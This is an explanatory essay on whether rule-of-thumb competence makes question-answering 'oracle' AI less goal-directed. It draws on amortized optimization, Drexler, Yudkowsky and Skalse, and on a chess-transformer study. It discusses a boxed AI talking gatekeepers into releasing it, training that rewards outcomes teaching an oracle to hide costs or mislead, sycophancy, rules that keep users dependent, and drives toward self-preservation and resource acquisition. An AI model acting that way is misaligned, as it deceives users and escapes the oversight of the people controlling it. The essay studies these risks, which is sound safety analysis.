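# Whether heuristic-based competence makes question-answering systems less goal-directed

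## Question-answering systems, heuristics, search and goals

A question-answering system, or oracle, is an AI whose only output is answers to questions; a person reads the answers and decides how to use them. Some people expect such a system to be safe because, they argue, its skill comes from a very large number of learned rules of thumb, so it has no single objective to pursue in the world. Critics reply that a system made of many rules can still pursue goals, and that training on harder questions favours one general search process. Both arguments depend on the words "heuristic", "search", "optimization" and "goal", which different papers use in different senses, and part of the disagreement changes or disappears once one fixes their meanings.

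Oracle AI began as a proposal for confining an AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an AI with no physical manipulators that people can reach only through text messages. It contrasts this design, also known as "AI-in-a-box", with "genies", which carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. The paper rates a boxed AI as safer than a free one. It also considers a boxed AI easier to specify, because rival political groups would agree on what a safe oracle does (stay in the box, answer accurately) but never on the values of an autonomous machine. However, a boxed AI could still affect the world through its answers. In 2002 the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a boxed AI and, in three of five attempts, talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him, although each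 gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by refusing. These small games between people show that text can persuade a reader who is determined to resist, but they leave open whether a machine would try. The paper's worst cases all assume a system that has the goal of getting out, and the argument from heuristics challenges that assumption.

### Rules, search and training

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of a situation directly to a response, without comparing the outcomes of alternatives. An example is "If the sky is dark, take an umbrella." A bag of heuristics is a system whose competence comes from many such rules, with no single procedure behind them. Search means generating candidates at run time, scoring them against an objective and keeping the best.

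A system can play chess using memorised moves or search. *Searching for Search*, an essay on detecting search inside neural networks, compares a memorised book of openings with a much shorter program that searches the future consequences of moves and could, in principle, find the same openings. The program takes less space to write down but far more computation to run. Explicit search is search by a program outside the network, such as a chess engine exploring a tree of moves. Unified search would be one general search procedure that a system applied to many kinds of question, from chess to chemistry.

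The border between heuristics and search is not sharp. A thermostat can be described as following a rule, or as searching a space with two options, "up" and "down". *Searching for Searching for Search*, a later essay, tries to define search in a way that covers random generation with pruning, gradient descent and binary search, but the resulting definition is so broad that its author calls it useless. The narrower definition above misses some borderline cases but classifies the clear ones unambiguously. The essay also notes that a network with a limited number of steps can approximate a search with a series of heuristics, so a system may fall anywhere between the two.

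The limit on steps comes from the forward pass, which is one run of a neural network from input to output. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers, which caps the number of consecutive steps. A subroutine that the network needs twice must exist twice, in different layers, and a long tree search does not fit in one pass. The cap is looser for a whole answer, because a language model runs one pass for each word or word fragment, and each pass reads what the earlier ones wrote.

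Developers train such networks mainly by imitation and by reinforcement. In imitation, they show the network an input with the output that a person or other source gave, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to bring its own output closer to that one. Predicting the next word of existing text is imitation on a huge scale. In reinforcement, the network produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training uses the reward, but the forward pass that later answers a user need not compute any reward.

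### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* brought into AI safety a distinction from statistics that lines up with heuristics and search. Direct optimization solves each new case by search when it arrives. In the notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, it computes

$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x),$$

where $x$ is the case, $y$ ranges over candidate answers, and $f$ is the cost of giving answer $y$ in case $x$. A new $x$ means a new minimisation.

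Amortized optimization learns from many solved cases a function that gives the answer to a new case at once. Write $\hat{y}_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and $p(x)$ for the distribution of cases that training draws on. Then training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \left\| \hat{y}_\theta(x) - y^{\star}(x) \right\|^2 .$$

The minimisation is now over weights instead of answers, and it happens once, ahead of time. The system then answers by evaluating $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ in a forward pass. Training does not strictly require the solved cases. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) puts the network's own answers into the cost function and minimises $\mathbb{E}\, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x)$ over the weights. Either way, what Amos calls a fully amortized model never uses $f$ again after training, whereas a semi-amortized model does, typically to improve a first guess over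 several steps.

The term comes from spreading a cost over many uses, which can save a lot of time. In Amos's example, a network that models images of handwritten digits produces solutions to a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds, about 20,000 times as long.

Millidge classes nearly all current machine learning as amortized, including every network trained by imitation and reinforcement learners that act without planning. Planners such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible moves before each decision, are direct. Many strong systems combine the two. In the Go program AlphaGo, learned networks suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search refines the result. Millidge expects the two kinds to fail differently in unfamiliar situations, because a direct optimizer with enough computing power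 can do things unlike anything it did before, while an amortized one depends on how well its learned function generalizes from the training cases. He cautions, however, that for some problems the best way to fit the training cases may be to learn to solve the problem directly, so training could build a direct optimizer inside the amortized function.

### A closed road

A network of 1,000 towns joined by two-way roads has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of towns. A system that guides travellers between them could compute and store the shortest route for every pair in advance, or it could store only the road map and run a shortest-path search for each request.

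Suppose four of the towns are connected by these roads: A–B (10 km), B–D (10 km), A–C (15 km) and C–D (12 km), with no shorter route through other towns. A traveller wants to go from A to D. The store returns "A, B, D" at once. The search starts at A and repeatedly explores onward from the town closest to A that it has reached but not yet explored. It reaches B at 10 km and C at 15 km. It then reaches D at 20 km through B, compared with 27 km through C, so it also returns "A, B, D". While the roads stay the same, nobody could tell the two methods apart by their answers.

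If the road from B to D is closed, the store still returns "A, B, D", and the traveller gets stuck at B. Asking again from B doesn't help, because the stored route from there is the closed road. Since no other road leads on from B, the search, run on a map without the closed road, returns "A, C, D", which is 27 km. Even if she learns of the closure only on arriving at B, a new search gets her to D by sending her back through A and C, another 37 km.

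The search can do this only because its map is up to date. If nobody deletes the closed road, it returns the same blocked route as the store, because a search can do no better than the model it searches over. The store's owner can also fix the store by rebuilding it overnight, which amounts to retraining, or by adding a rule such as "if the road is closed, return to the last junction and take the next road", which would help many travellers without any comparison of routes.

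A learned function might be trained on 400,000 of the pairs and answer the rest from regularities, such as heading for the nearest main road, rather than storing every route. It could also handle closures if they were included in its input and training, but the number of cases grows quickly. With 2,000 roads, single closures give 2,000 × 499,500, or about a billion, combinations of closure and journey, and closures of two roads at once give about a trillion. No training set covers all of these, so the function's accuracy depends on whether the regularities it learned carry over to cases outside its training, whereas the search needs only the corrected map.

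### Three senses of "goal-directed"

On the strictest reading, a system has a goal only if it stores an objective internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The test depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues think that image classifiers in general are not optimizers either. They think the same of plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected, whereas human brains also run searches of their own. They call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimizer, and its objective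 may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The route-finding program passes the test, since it contains a measure of distance and minimises it.

On a looser reading, whether a system is goal-directed depends on what happens in the world. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Builders at work on a house form such a system, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, they put it up again the next day. Billiard balls do not, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint's definition also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A barrier would stop the ball, however, while a robot with the job of getting it to the bottom could lift it over. Here, "goal-directed" means tending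 to bring about a particular outcome and changing means when the usual ones fail, as the robot can.

This second reading requires neither a stored objective nor a search. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which tries out explicit options and picks among them, from control, which steers along the single path it takes. Thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles are controllers with no selection inside, and Demski objects that the definition in Hubinger and colleagues leaves out such systems even when they are powerful. A chess program is a controller over the course of a game and uses selection to choose each move. The route program is not a controller, because it does nothing if the traveller takes a wrong turn and does not ask again.

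The remaining sense of goal-directedness concerns prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Building on this idea, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it is optimizing for that outcome predicts its behaviour well. For example, assuming that a mouse is optimizing for reaching cheese predicts its behaviour well if it goes to whichever side the cheese is on, but not if it wanders at random. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, similarly classify systems as agents or devices, and hold that the label depends on what the observer already knows.

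Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties with such definitions that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same steps. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. This is a strong objection to inferring a system's one true goal from its behaviour. It is weaker when an observer names an outcome beforehand, such as the user ending up in agreement with the system, and checks whether the system changes its behaviour to secure it.

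A bag of heuristics has, more or less by definition, no stored objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. It can still reach an outcome despite disturbances, and assuming it has a goal can be the best way to predict what it does.

### Two axes

A system's inner method and its aim therefore need separate treatment. The treatment of aims follows Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”*, which distinguishes a program that solves a computational problem from a system that pushes its environment in some direction. A linear-program solver runs an optimization algorithm but does not steer its environment. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that acts from a table of learned values comes to push its environment consistently in one direction, but it runs no optimization algorithm while it acts. Combining the distinctions of method and aim gives a grid.

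| | Aimed at a correct answer | Aimed at a state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Heuristic** | Image classifier | Homing ant |
| **Search** | Theorem prover | Planning robot |

A system without a stored objective is "aimed at" the result that training or evolution shaped its rules to produce. The image classifier turns pixels into a label in one forward pass, and its training rewarded only the right label. The theorem prover generates chains of inference, checks them against the rules of logic and keeps one that ends in the theorem. The scoring does not depend on who reads the proof or what they do next. The ant gets back to its nest by following a few rules that respond to what it senses. The robot has a model of the room and a target position for the ball, and compares plans by where the ball would end up.

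Skalse thinks a well-known argument moves from the left column to the right without justification. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a powerful problem-solving program whose plan begins with acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt it. Skalse replies that being better at solving problems gives a program no reason to steer anything. A computer that only solves very large linear programs may well be a better solver than one that also tries to stop people switching it off.

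Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that every program runs on physical hardware, so every solver already acts on its environment. This seems weak, because Skalse requires a systematic push towards a particular state, not just some effect on the world. The second was that a training procedure can turn a system that only solves problems early in training into one that later steers its environment. This objection is more serious because it includes a mechanism.

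An oracle could belong in either column, because a sentence can be a correct answer and also a means of getting the reader to do something. A system that chooses outputs for their effects on the world, beyond whether they answer the question, is doing world-directed optimization. In the hopeful argument, the question-answering system belongs in the classifier's cell, but critics describe several ways it could leave. Its rules might combine to steer towards an outcome, as the ant's do. Training on users' approval might make it sycophantic, meaning that it says what pleases or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, which would move it to the right without any search. Engineers might supply the search from outside by placing the model in a wrapper loop, a program that calls it repeatedly, scores or acts on its outputs, and feeds the results back. And if harder questions do favour unified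 search, training would move the system down into the theorem prover's cell. Skalse's complaint applies to anyone who treats that downward move as already a move to the right.

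## The argument that a heuristic answerer has no goal to pursue

The hopeful argument groups question-answering systems with image classifiers. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early argument of this kind, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which generates and displays information, leaving the user to follow the route or ignore it. It takes no actions in order to maximise some quantity. He called such a system a tool rather than an agent.

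Google Maps could be a tool in this sense whether it looks routes up or searches for them, so Karnofsky's distinction concerns what happens to the results. The argument from heuristics adds a claim about how the system gets them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system answers well because training stored many local rules in it, each of which maps some features of a question to part of an answer.
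2. These rules share no objective that ranks states of the world from better to worse.
3. World-directed optimization needs such a ranking, together with a process that picks means according to it.
4. So the system does no world-directed optimization, and in particular it will not seek influence or resources as a means to its answers.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 supports premise 2, since a system whose skill comes from thousands of separate rules has no obvious place for a common objective. It does not prove premise 2, because one of the rules, or several acting together, might still do the ranking.

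Suppose a town council asks how to cut its water use by a tenth. A bag of heuristics connects "town" and "water use" with leaks, meters and prices, and writes a paragraph on each. It never compares possible futures, so it has no step at which it could choose "take control of the pumping station" over "fit meters". A system that searched for the output leading to the future with the lowest water use would have such a step. It would also have a reason to exaggerate the drought, or to ask for more computing power, whenever that would lower the town's water use.

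The conclusion is narrower than "safe". The paragraph on prices could be wrong, or the council could do something foolish with it.

### Staying near the training data

The best technical support for the argument comes from Millidge. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* he asks what each kind of optimizer would do with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem in front of it, however strange that solution was. An amortized optimizer would converge on

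$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}),$$

the probability of each answer $y$ to the case $x$, given the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of solved cases. More computing power buys a better estimate of this distribution and nothing else. If the distribution gives no significant probability to harmful answers, a larger network should therefore be a safer one. The main remaining danger is misgeneralization, where the network gives a harmful answer more probability than the data warrant.

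Millidge uses the example, sometimes imagined by alignment researchers, of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The model estimates which texts are likely given its dataset. No dataset from 2022 contains a real textbook from 2100, but many contain people's guesses about what such a book would say, and a better model produces better imitations of those guesses. Millidge allows that a model might reach a correct solution by misgeneralizing, but he expects this to become less likely as models improve.

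He also expects fewer surprises from amortized systems. A chess program that searches the tree of moves needs only the rules and enough computing power to become arbitrarily strong, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games. Since the returns to more data and computing power diminish steeply, he thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely and developers could, in theory, work out how a system would behave in unfamiliar situations before releasing it.

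The argument depends heavily on the training data making harmful answers improbable. People's writing contains sales talk, lies and threats, so an accurate model of it will assign them some probability in contexts where people would write them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that even a system that only imitates people could pick up ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws, and combine them with advantages no person has, such as running many copies of itself in parallel. On this view, staying near the training data is reassuring only if someone has checked what the data contain.

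The textbook example also concerns a network trained only to predict existing text. If developers then reinforce it on problems whose answers a program can check, it will learn partly from solutions that no person wrote. Millidge's formula still applies, but $\mathcal{D}$ now includes those solutions, so a wider range of answers counts as "near the data".

Transformers that play strong chess without an explicit search program are probably the best evidence that stored rules can produce a great deal of skill. Millidge is "pretty uncertain" whether such rules account for all of it. He thinks it would be hard for training to build a powerful direct optimizer inside a single forward pass, but he is less sure about what could form across many. He thinks chain-of-thought prompting, where the user has a model write out intermediate steps, draws out a basic form of direct optimization. A system that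 reasons at length before it answers therefore fits premise 1 only in part.

The conclusion could still be true despite this, since premise 2 can be true even if premise 1 is false. For example, a search through possible proofs ranks them by a score that doesn't depend on any state of the world outside the proof.

### Bounded tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) reaches much the same conclusion without relying on rules of thumb. It pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task of limited scope, budget and duration. Drexler's standard example is machine translation. A good translator draws on very broad knowledge, because texts may be about chemistry, sport or law. Google's system still has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and applying more intelligence to the sentence would not widen that goal.

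Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the second claim. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and acquiring a second data centre for that goal would waste effort. Training that penalises wasted effort will tend to remove it. The reasons for self-preservation and resource acquisition apply to goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future.

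A goal can be unbounded even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. "Answer this question as accurately as possible" is unbounded in the same way, but "Give the best answer that this network can produce in ten seconds" is bounded, provided the system cannot alter the network or the clock.

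Drexler also disputes two common reasons for expecting goals in any capable system. The first is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to meet, since an agent that acts only once cannot be inconsistent, and neither can a fixed function from text to text, however much knowledge it contains. Meeting them is therefore not evidence that a system has plans for the world. The second reason is reinforcement learning, which can look like training a system to want reward. Drexler points out that researchers who train one agent on many Atari games have to keep rescaling the scores from the different games, which makes sense for signals used to adjust the agent but not for a measure of what the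 agent values.

A forum commenter replying to Yudkowsky argues more simply that a system with no goals cannot generate subgoals, dangerous or otherwise. A toaster toasts because it can do nothing else, and nobody needs to restrain it with a goal of toasting. A complex system, such as a web search engine, may be special-purpose in the same way. It has subtasks, but the commenter insists that a subtask is not a subgoal. One way to distinguish them is by what happens after a failure. A spreadsheet that must sum a column before computing an average has a subtask. If the column is missing, the spreadsheet returns an error, whereas a system with a subgoal would look for the column.

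This helps the argument only if the answerer really is like the spreadsheet, which is what premise 2 asserts.

### Aims that nothing inside stores

If a goal has to be a stored objective, then a heuristic answerer has no goal, but this shows only that it lacks a stored objective. It doesn't settle the worry that an oracle's answers might steer people, because the homing ant shows that a system can pursue an objective effectively without storing it.

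Suppose an answering system has three rules. If a user doubts an answer, it restates the answer more confidently. If the user mentions asking somebody else, it lists the drawbacks of doing so. If the user seems about to leave, it offers a related question. A developer could defend each rule on its own. Together they tend to keep the user relying on the system, and each responds to a different way that reliance might end. If the developer deletes the rule about related questions, the other two still work. The system doesn't represent reliance, but it tends to produce reliance and, within limits, switches to another means when one fails.

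Such a set of rules might come about by accident, but training can also select it. Write $r(s)$ for the output that a rule $r$ gives in situation $s$, and $w(r(s), s)$ for what then happens in the world. If the training signal $R$ scores what happens, then the rules that training strengthens are those with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, R\big(w(r(s), s)\big) \,\right].$$

The rule only maps $s$ to an output. The ranking of outcomes is in $R$, outside the system, and it shaped the rule before anyone asked the system a question. If $R$ instead compares $r(s)$ with a known correct answer, it no longer depends on the consequences $w$, and training pushes only towards correctness. So premise 3 is right that steering requires a ranking and a process of selection, but both can be part of training and absent when the system answers.

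Drexler describes a similar effect among whole systems. Software that provides a valuable service without disrupting its own operation is less likely to be scrapped, and AI systems acquire resources by being useful to people who pay for them, or by theft and fraud. He calls the resulting self-preservation and resource acquisition tropisms, a word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light. He denies that they amount to a will, any more than an economy or an ecosystem has one, and he seems right. But even if a heuristic answerer would not seek influence or resources, as the numbered argument concludes, it could still gain some of both through a tropism.

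However, training instills only tendencies similar to those it rewarded. A system that learned from users' reactions has rules for what pleased those users, but no rule for breaking into the server that records the reactions, unless training rewarded something close enough for the rule to carry over. The argument therefore gives much stronger grounds for ruling out new strategies than familiar ones, which include most of the ways a sentence can influence its reader.

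Developers should therefore be careful about what they score. Suppose that fitting meters would cut the town's water use by 10%, and that the council will adopt the plan with probability 0.5 if the advice is candid about costs and 0.9 if it hides them. A score based on results gives candid advice 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and misleading advice 0.9 × 10 = 9, so training on that score teaches the system to mislead. In his discussion of advice, Drexler proposes scoring the result on the condition that the council accepts the advice. Both versions then get 10, so hiding the costs doesn't raise the score.

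The independence holds only if the wording affects nothing except the decision. If a frightening report made residents save 14% once the council had adopted meters, the conditional score would favour that report, true or not. So the proposal removes the pressure to manipulate the choice but leaves some pressure to manipulate how people carry it out. Drexler himself notes a different weakness, which is that when developers compete and their success depends on demand, the most seductive advice may win however any one company scores its answers, much as false news stories spread because they attract attention.

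### The narrow target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, says that an oracle needs goals in order to decide how to think, whereas people who propose one usually say that it would not need goals because it would just answer questions. He argues that it has to plan what knowledge to acquire, make sense of its observations, pick the answer out of all possible responses and improve its own code. A random arrangement of computer memory would do none of this, so the system has to hit a very small target. He thinks people overlook this because answering "7:30" when somebody asks the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though the answer depends on a brain that evolution shaped, a watch that somebody worked to buy, and the skill of turning one's head to look at it.

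The target really is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers of 100 fragments, and hardly any of them are even sentences. But the size of the target measures only how much selection took place, not when or where. The store of shortest routes hits a small target every time a traveller asks for a route, yet it contains nothing like a goal, because the search ran when somebody built it. Yudkowsky anticipates a quibble about terminology and insists that the optimization pressure has to be present. It does, but amortization allows it to be applied during training instead of when the system answers a question.

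His case is stronger for an oracle that directs its own learning. Which experiment should come next depends on what the system is trying to find out, and better instruments or more computers will usually help it find out. Drexler answers that developers can separate learning from performance. Engineers choose the data and run the training, and the translator they release learns nothing from its work. An answerer that decides for itself which documents to read or which tests to run loses some of that separation.

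Yudkowsky also gives an example that should worry anyone reassured that the optimization happened earlier. Natural selection optimized people only for replication, but it produced creatures with drives of their own, who have altered much of the Earth's land. A selection process can therefore produce a system that searches and has wants, as well as one that follows rules.

The toaster reply to Yudkowsky compares two black boxes that behave identically. One does its job because it can do nothing else. The other is a general problem solver that does only that job because of its goal. An outside observer cannot tell them apart by their behavior or by the complexity of the job, so excellent answers do not show that a system has a goal. This succeeds as a reply to the claim that good answers require goals.

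This argument is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular box. If behaviour cannot reveal a goal, it cannot rule one out, and two boxes that agree on every question so far may differ on the next, as the route store and the route search did when a road closed. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* argues that the world would agree more easily on a rule that advanced AIs may only put pixels on a screen than on limits for AIs that act. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that is not secretly an agent. Steve, who wrote the post, replied that it assumed somebody would solve that problem and did not claim that doing so was easy. He has since added a note that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

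### The plan and the planner

Another reply accepts that the system pursues no goal but holds that this helps little. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a dialogue by the forum writer Raemon, based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most plans that work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. He also argues that most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan ranked high for effectiveness alone will rarely happen to respect them. No agent is choosing from the list, but someone who asks an honest oracle for a plan that works will probably get one of these harmful plans.

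Raemon doubts that people reading the plans could always recognise the bad ones and throw them out, and expects that they would have to go through a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth adds that people picture 100 plans of which half are reasonable, when the number of possible plans is exponentially large and most of them don't work at all. He thinks the danger comes from the difficulty of searching for a good plan, whoever or whatever does the searching. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* had made the point more bluntly years earlier, arguing that somebody could ask even a friendly oracle how to take over the world and get an answer that worked.

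This reply disputes none of the three premises, but it lowers the value of the conclusion, since the people who carry out the plan do the acquiring. Its force depends on how the oracle's list of plans is ranked. Wentworth's character ranks plans by their chance of success. A heuristic answerer of Millidge's kind draws on something closer to a list ranked by resemblance to what people have written, with drug trials and screening programmes near the top. Those plans are mostly decent because the people who wrote them were mostly decent, but they have not yet cured cancer, and both facts result from the plans' closeness to the data. So the dangerous-plan reply applies to a heuristic answerer roughly in proportion to how far the answerer can improve on its data.

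The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose exchanges with Yudkowsky had prompted the dialogue, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other requests. The argument has the same form each time, but he does not find every version equally convincing.

| Version | Request | Does the argument hold, according to Ngo? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly not |
| B | Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely not |
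| C | Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers | He guesses not |
| D | Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| E | Cure cancer | Open |
| F | Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| G | Take over the USA | Open |
| H | Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| I | Take over the galaxy | Yes, he concedes for the sake of argument |

Ngo asks how curing cancer differs from playing chess. Curing cancer takes a lot of agency when people do it, but evolution selected people very strongly for agency, while leaving them poor at many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. Ngo would therefore be surprised if systems much less agentic than people could not outperform them at a range of intellectual tasks.

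One commenter proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and entangled. Ngo broadly agreed but asked why the threshold should fall there, and not at tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold but gave an example they placed above it. An algorithm that only trades shares might found a billion-dollar company, but if the company has to sell a real product against strong competitors, the system must learn to outwit people, and it would then need to learn little more to outwit its makers.

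Others argued that even chess is unsafe. An oracle that looks for the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster might skip the opening moves and suggest asking him how his trip to Madrid went, so that he realises his affair is no longer a secret and loses on purpose. Real chess programs don't do this because their programmers can describe the whole space of moves and confine the search to it. Ngo accepted that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be dangerous with any request, but he was asking how agentic the first system able to meet each request would have to be. We can learn very little about that from the dangers of the most agentic system.

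This also seems the right question to ask about a heuristic answerer. Nobody in the exchange gives an argument that settles where to draw the line, and intuitions about requests D to H differ widely. The numbered argument depends on whether training can get a system to handle those requests by adding more rules, or has to build a general search along the way.

### Scientist AI

The name "heuristic answerer" combines two properties that a proposal by Bengio and colleagues treats separately. They define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, is intelligent but can take almost no actions.

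A chess network that proposes a move instantly, without looking ahead, can be described as an agent's policy whose learned behaviour does a form of implicit planning. Such a network can rely entirely on heuristics and still be agentic, because it acts move after move to win. Its agency comes from how its outputs are used in the game and from training that rewarded winning.

Bengio and colleagues' own design, the "Scientist AI", has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain its data and an inference machine that answers questions with the probability that an answer is true, given those theories. Generating theories and weighing them against evidence is much more like search than like a store of local rules. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless call the system non-agentic, for reasons unrelated to heuristics. Its training objective is fixed and independent of interactions with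 the real world, and it learns to explain what people write and do, whereas a chatbot learns to imitate or please them.

Even a pure predictor can influence events. A published forecast that one candidate will win an election may help her win. If so, more than one forecast could come true, and the one the system gives will partly decide the result. One proposed remedy is to have the system predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or cannot affect anything. A second copy of the system can also block a forecast that would sway the vote.

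Computing power plays a similar role in this design and in Millidge's argument. The design's objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power brings the system closer to it, and safety and accuracy improve together. But Millidge's system approaches the distribution of answers in its data, so a better model more faithfully reproduces false answers that people often give. The Scientist AI should instead approach the probability that an answer is true, and treat the fact that people give it as something else to explain. The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Bengio and colleagues offer a research plan for approximating it, but how a real system would behave at a finite scale is still unknown.

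Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the non-agentic Scientist AI could form an agent together with a user who repeatedly asked it how to reach some goal, followed its advice and reported what happened. They therefore want security measures and laws around such a system, as well as a safe design.

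## How transformers play strong chess without explicit search

The argument from heuristics rests on the premise that a system can be very skilled because training stored many local rules in it. Chess is a hard test of this premise because good play depends on what happens several moves later. For most of the history of computer chess, strong programs worked that out by searching a tree of moves and replies. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that plays very well without building such a tree.

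### Searching before training

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, started from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website. These games contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, the team gave Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, 50 milliseconds to search ahead and score the move. Stockfish scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from Lichess turns a score of $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

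$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A level position gives a win percentage of 50%, an advantage worth one pawn gives 59%, and one worth three pawns gives 75%. The resulting list has 15.3 billion moves, each with a win percentage. Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to evaluate them one at a time.

The team then trained transformers on the list. The largest had 270 million weights in 16 layers. Given a position and one legal move as text, it output a probability distribution over 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%. Training shifted probability towards the interval containing Stockfish's figure. This training is amortized optimization, with Stockfish supplying the solved cases.

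On each turn, a short program lists the legal moves, typically about 30. It runs the network once on each move, calculates the expected win percentage, and plays the move with the highest percentage.

This last step compares alternatives, so the program searches explicitly, though only one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues call their player searchless because it never examines the positions that could follow the move. Stockfish did all the deep search before training began.

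Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's top move directly, in one forward pass, without scoring and comparing the moves. In a small version with 9 million weights, this network solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while the network that scores every move solved 83.3%. The scoring network had far more data to learn from, because each position supplies about 30 move scores but only one top move. A further run with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that this, rather than the final comparison, explained the difference.

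The network must have learned regularities that carry over to new positions rather than simply looking positions up, since almost every new game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training set. But good play on new positions doesn't show whether those regularities are thousands of separate rules or something closer to a procedure.

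### How strong the network is

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} .$$

Under the Elo formula, a 100-point rating lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Players gain points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose them when they do worse. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating describes how someone does against a particular pool of opponents. If two pools rarely play each other, the same rating can come to represent different strengths in each.

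The 270-million-weight network reached a rating of 2895 against people in Lichess blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes. Against other programs on the site, it reached 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which count as solved only if the player finds every move.

Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament between engines, with 400 games for each pair. Two of the engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, come in versions with and without search. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same design. Each has a policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The policy network alone plays its most probable move. The value network alone tries each legal move and picks the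 one that leaves the opponent worst off. The full engine, like AlphaGo, adds a tree search, which ran 400 simulations per move in this tournament.

| Player | Search while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move deep | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full engine | Tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
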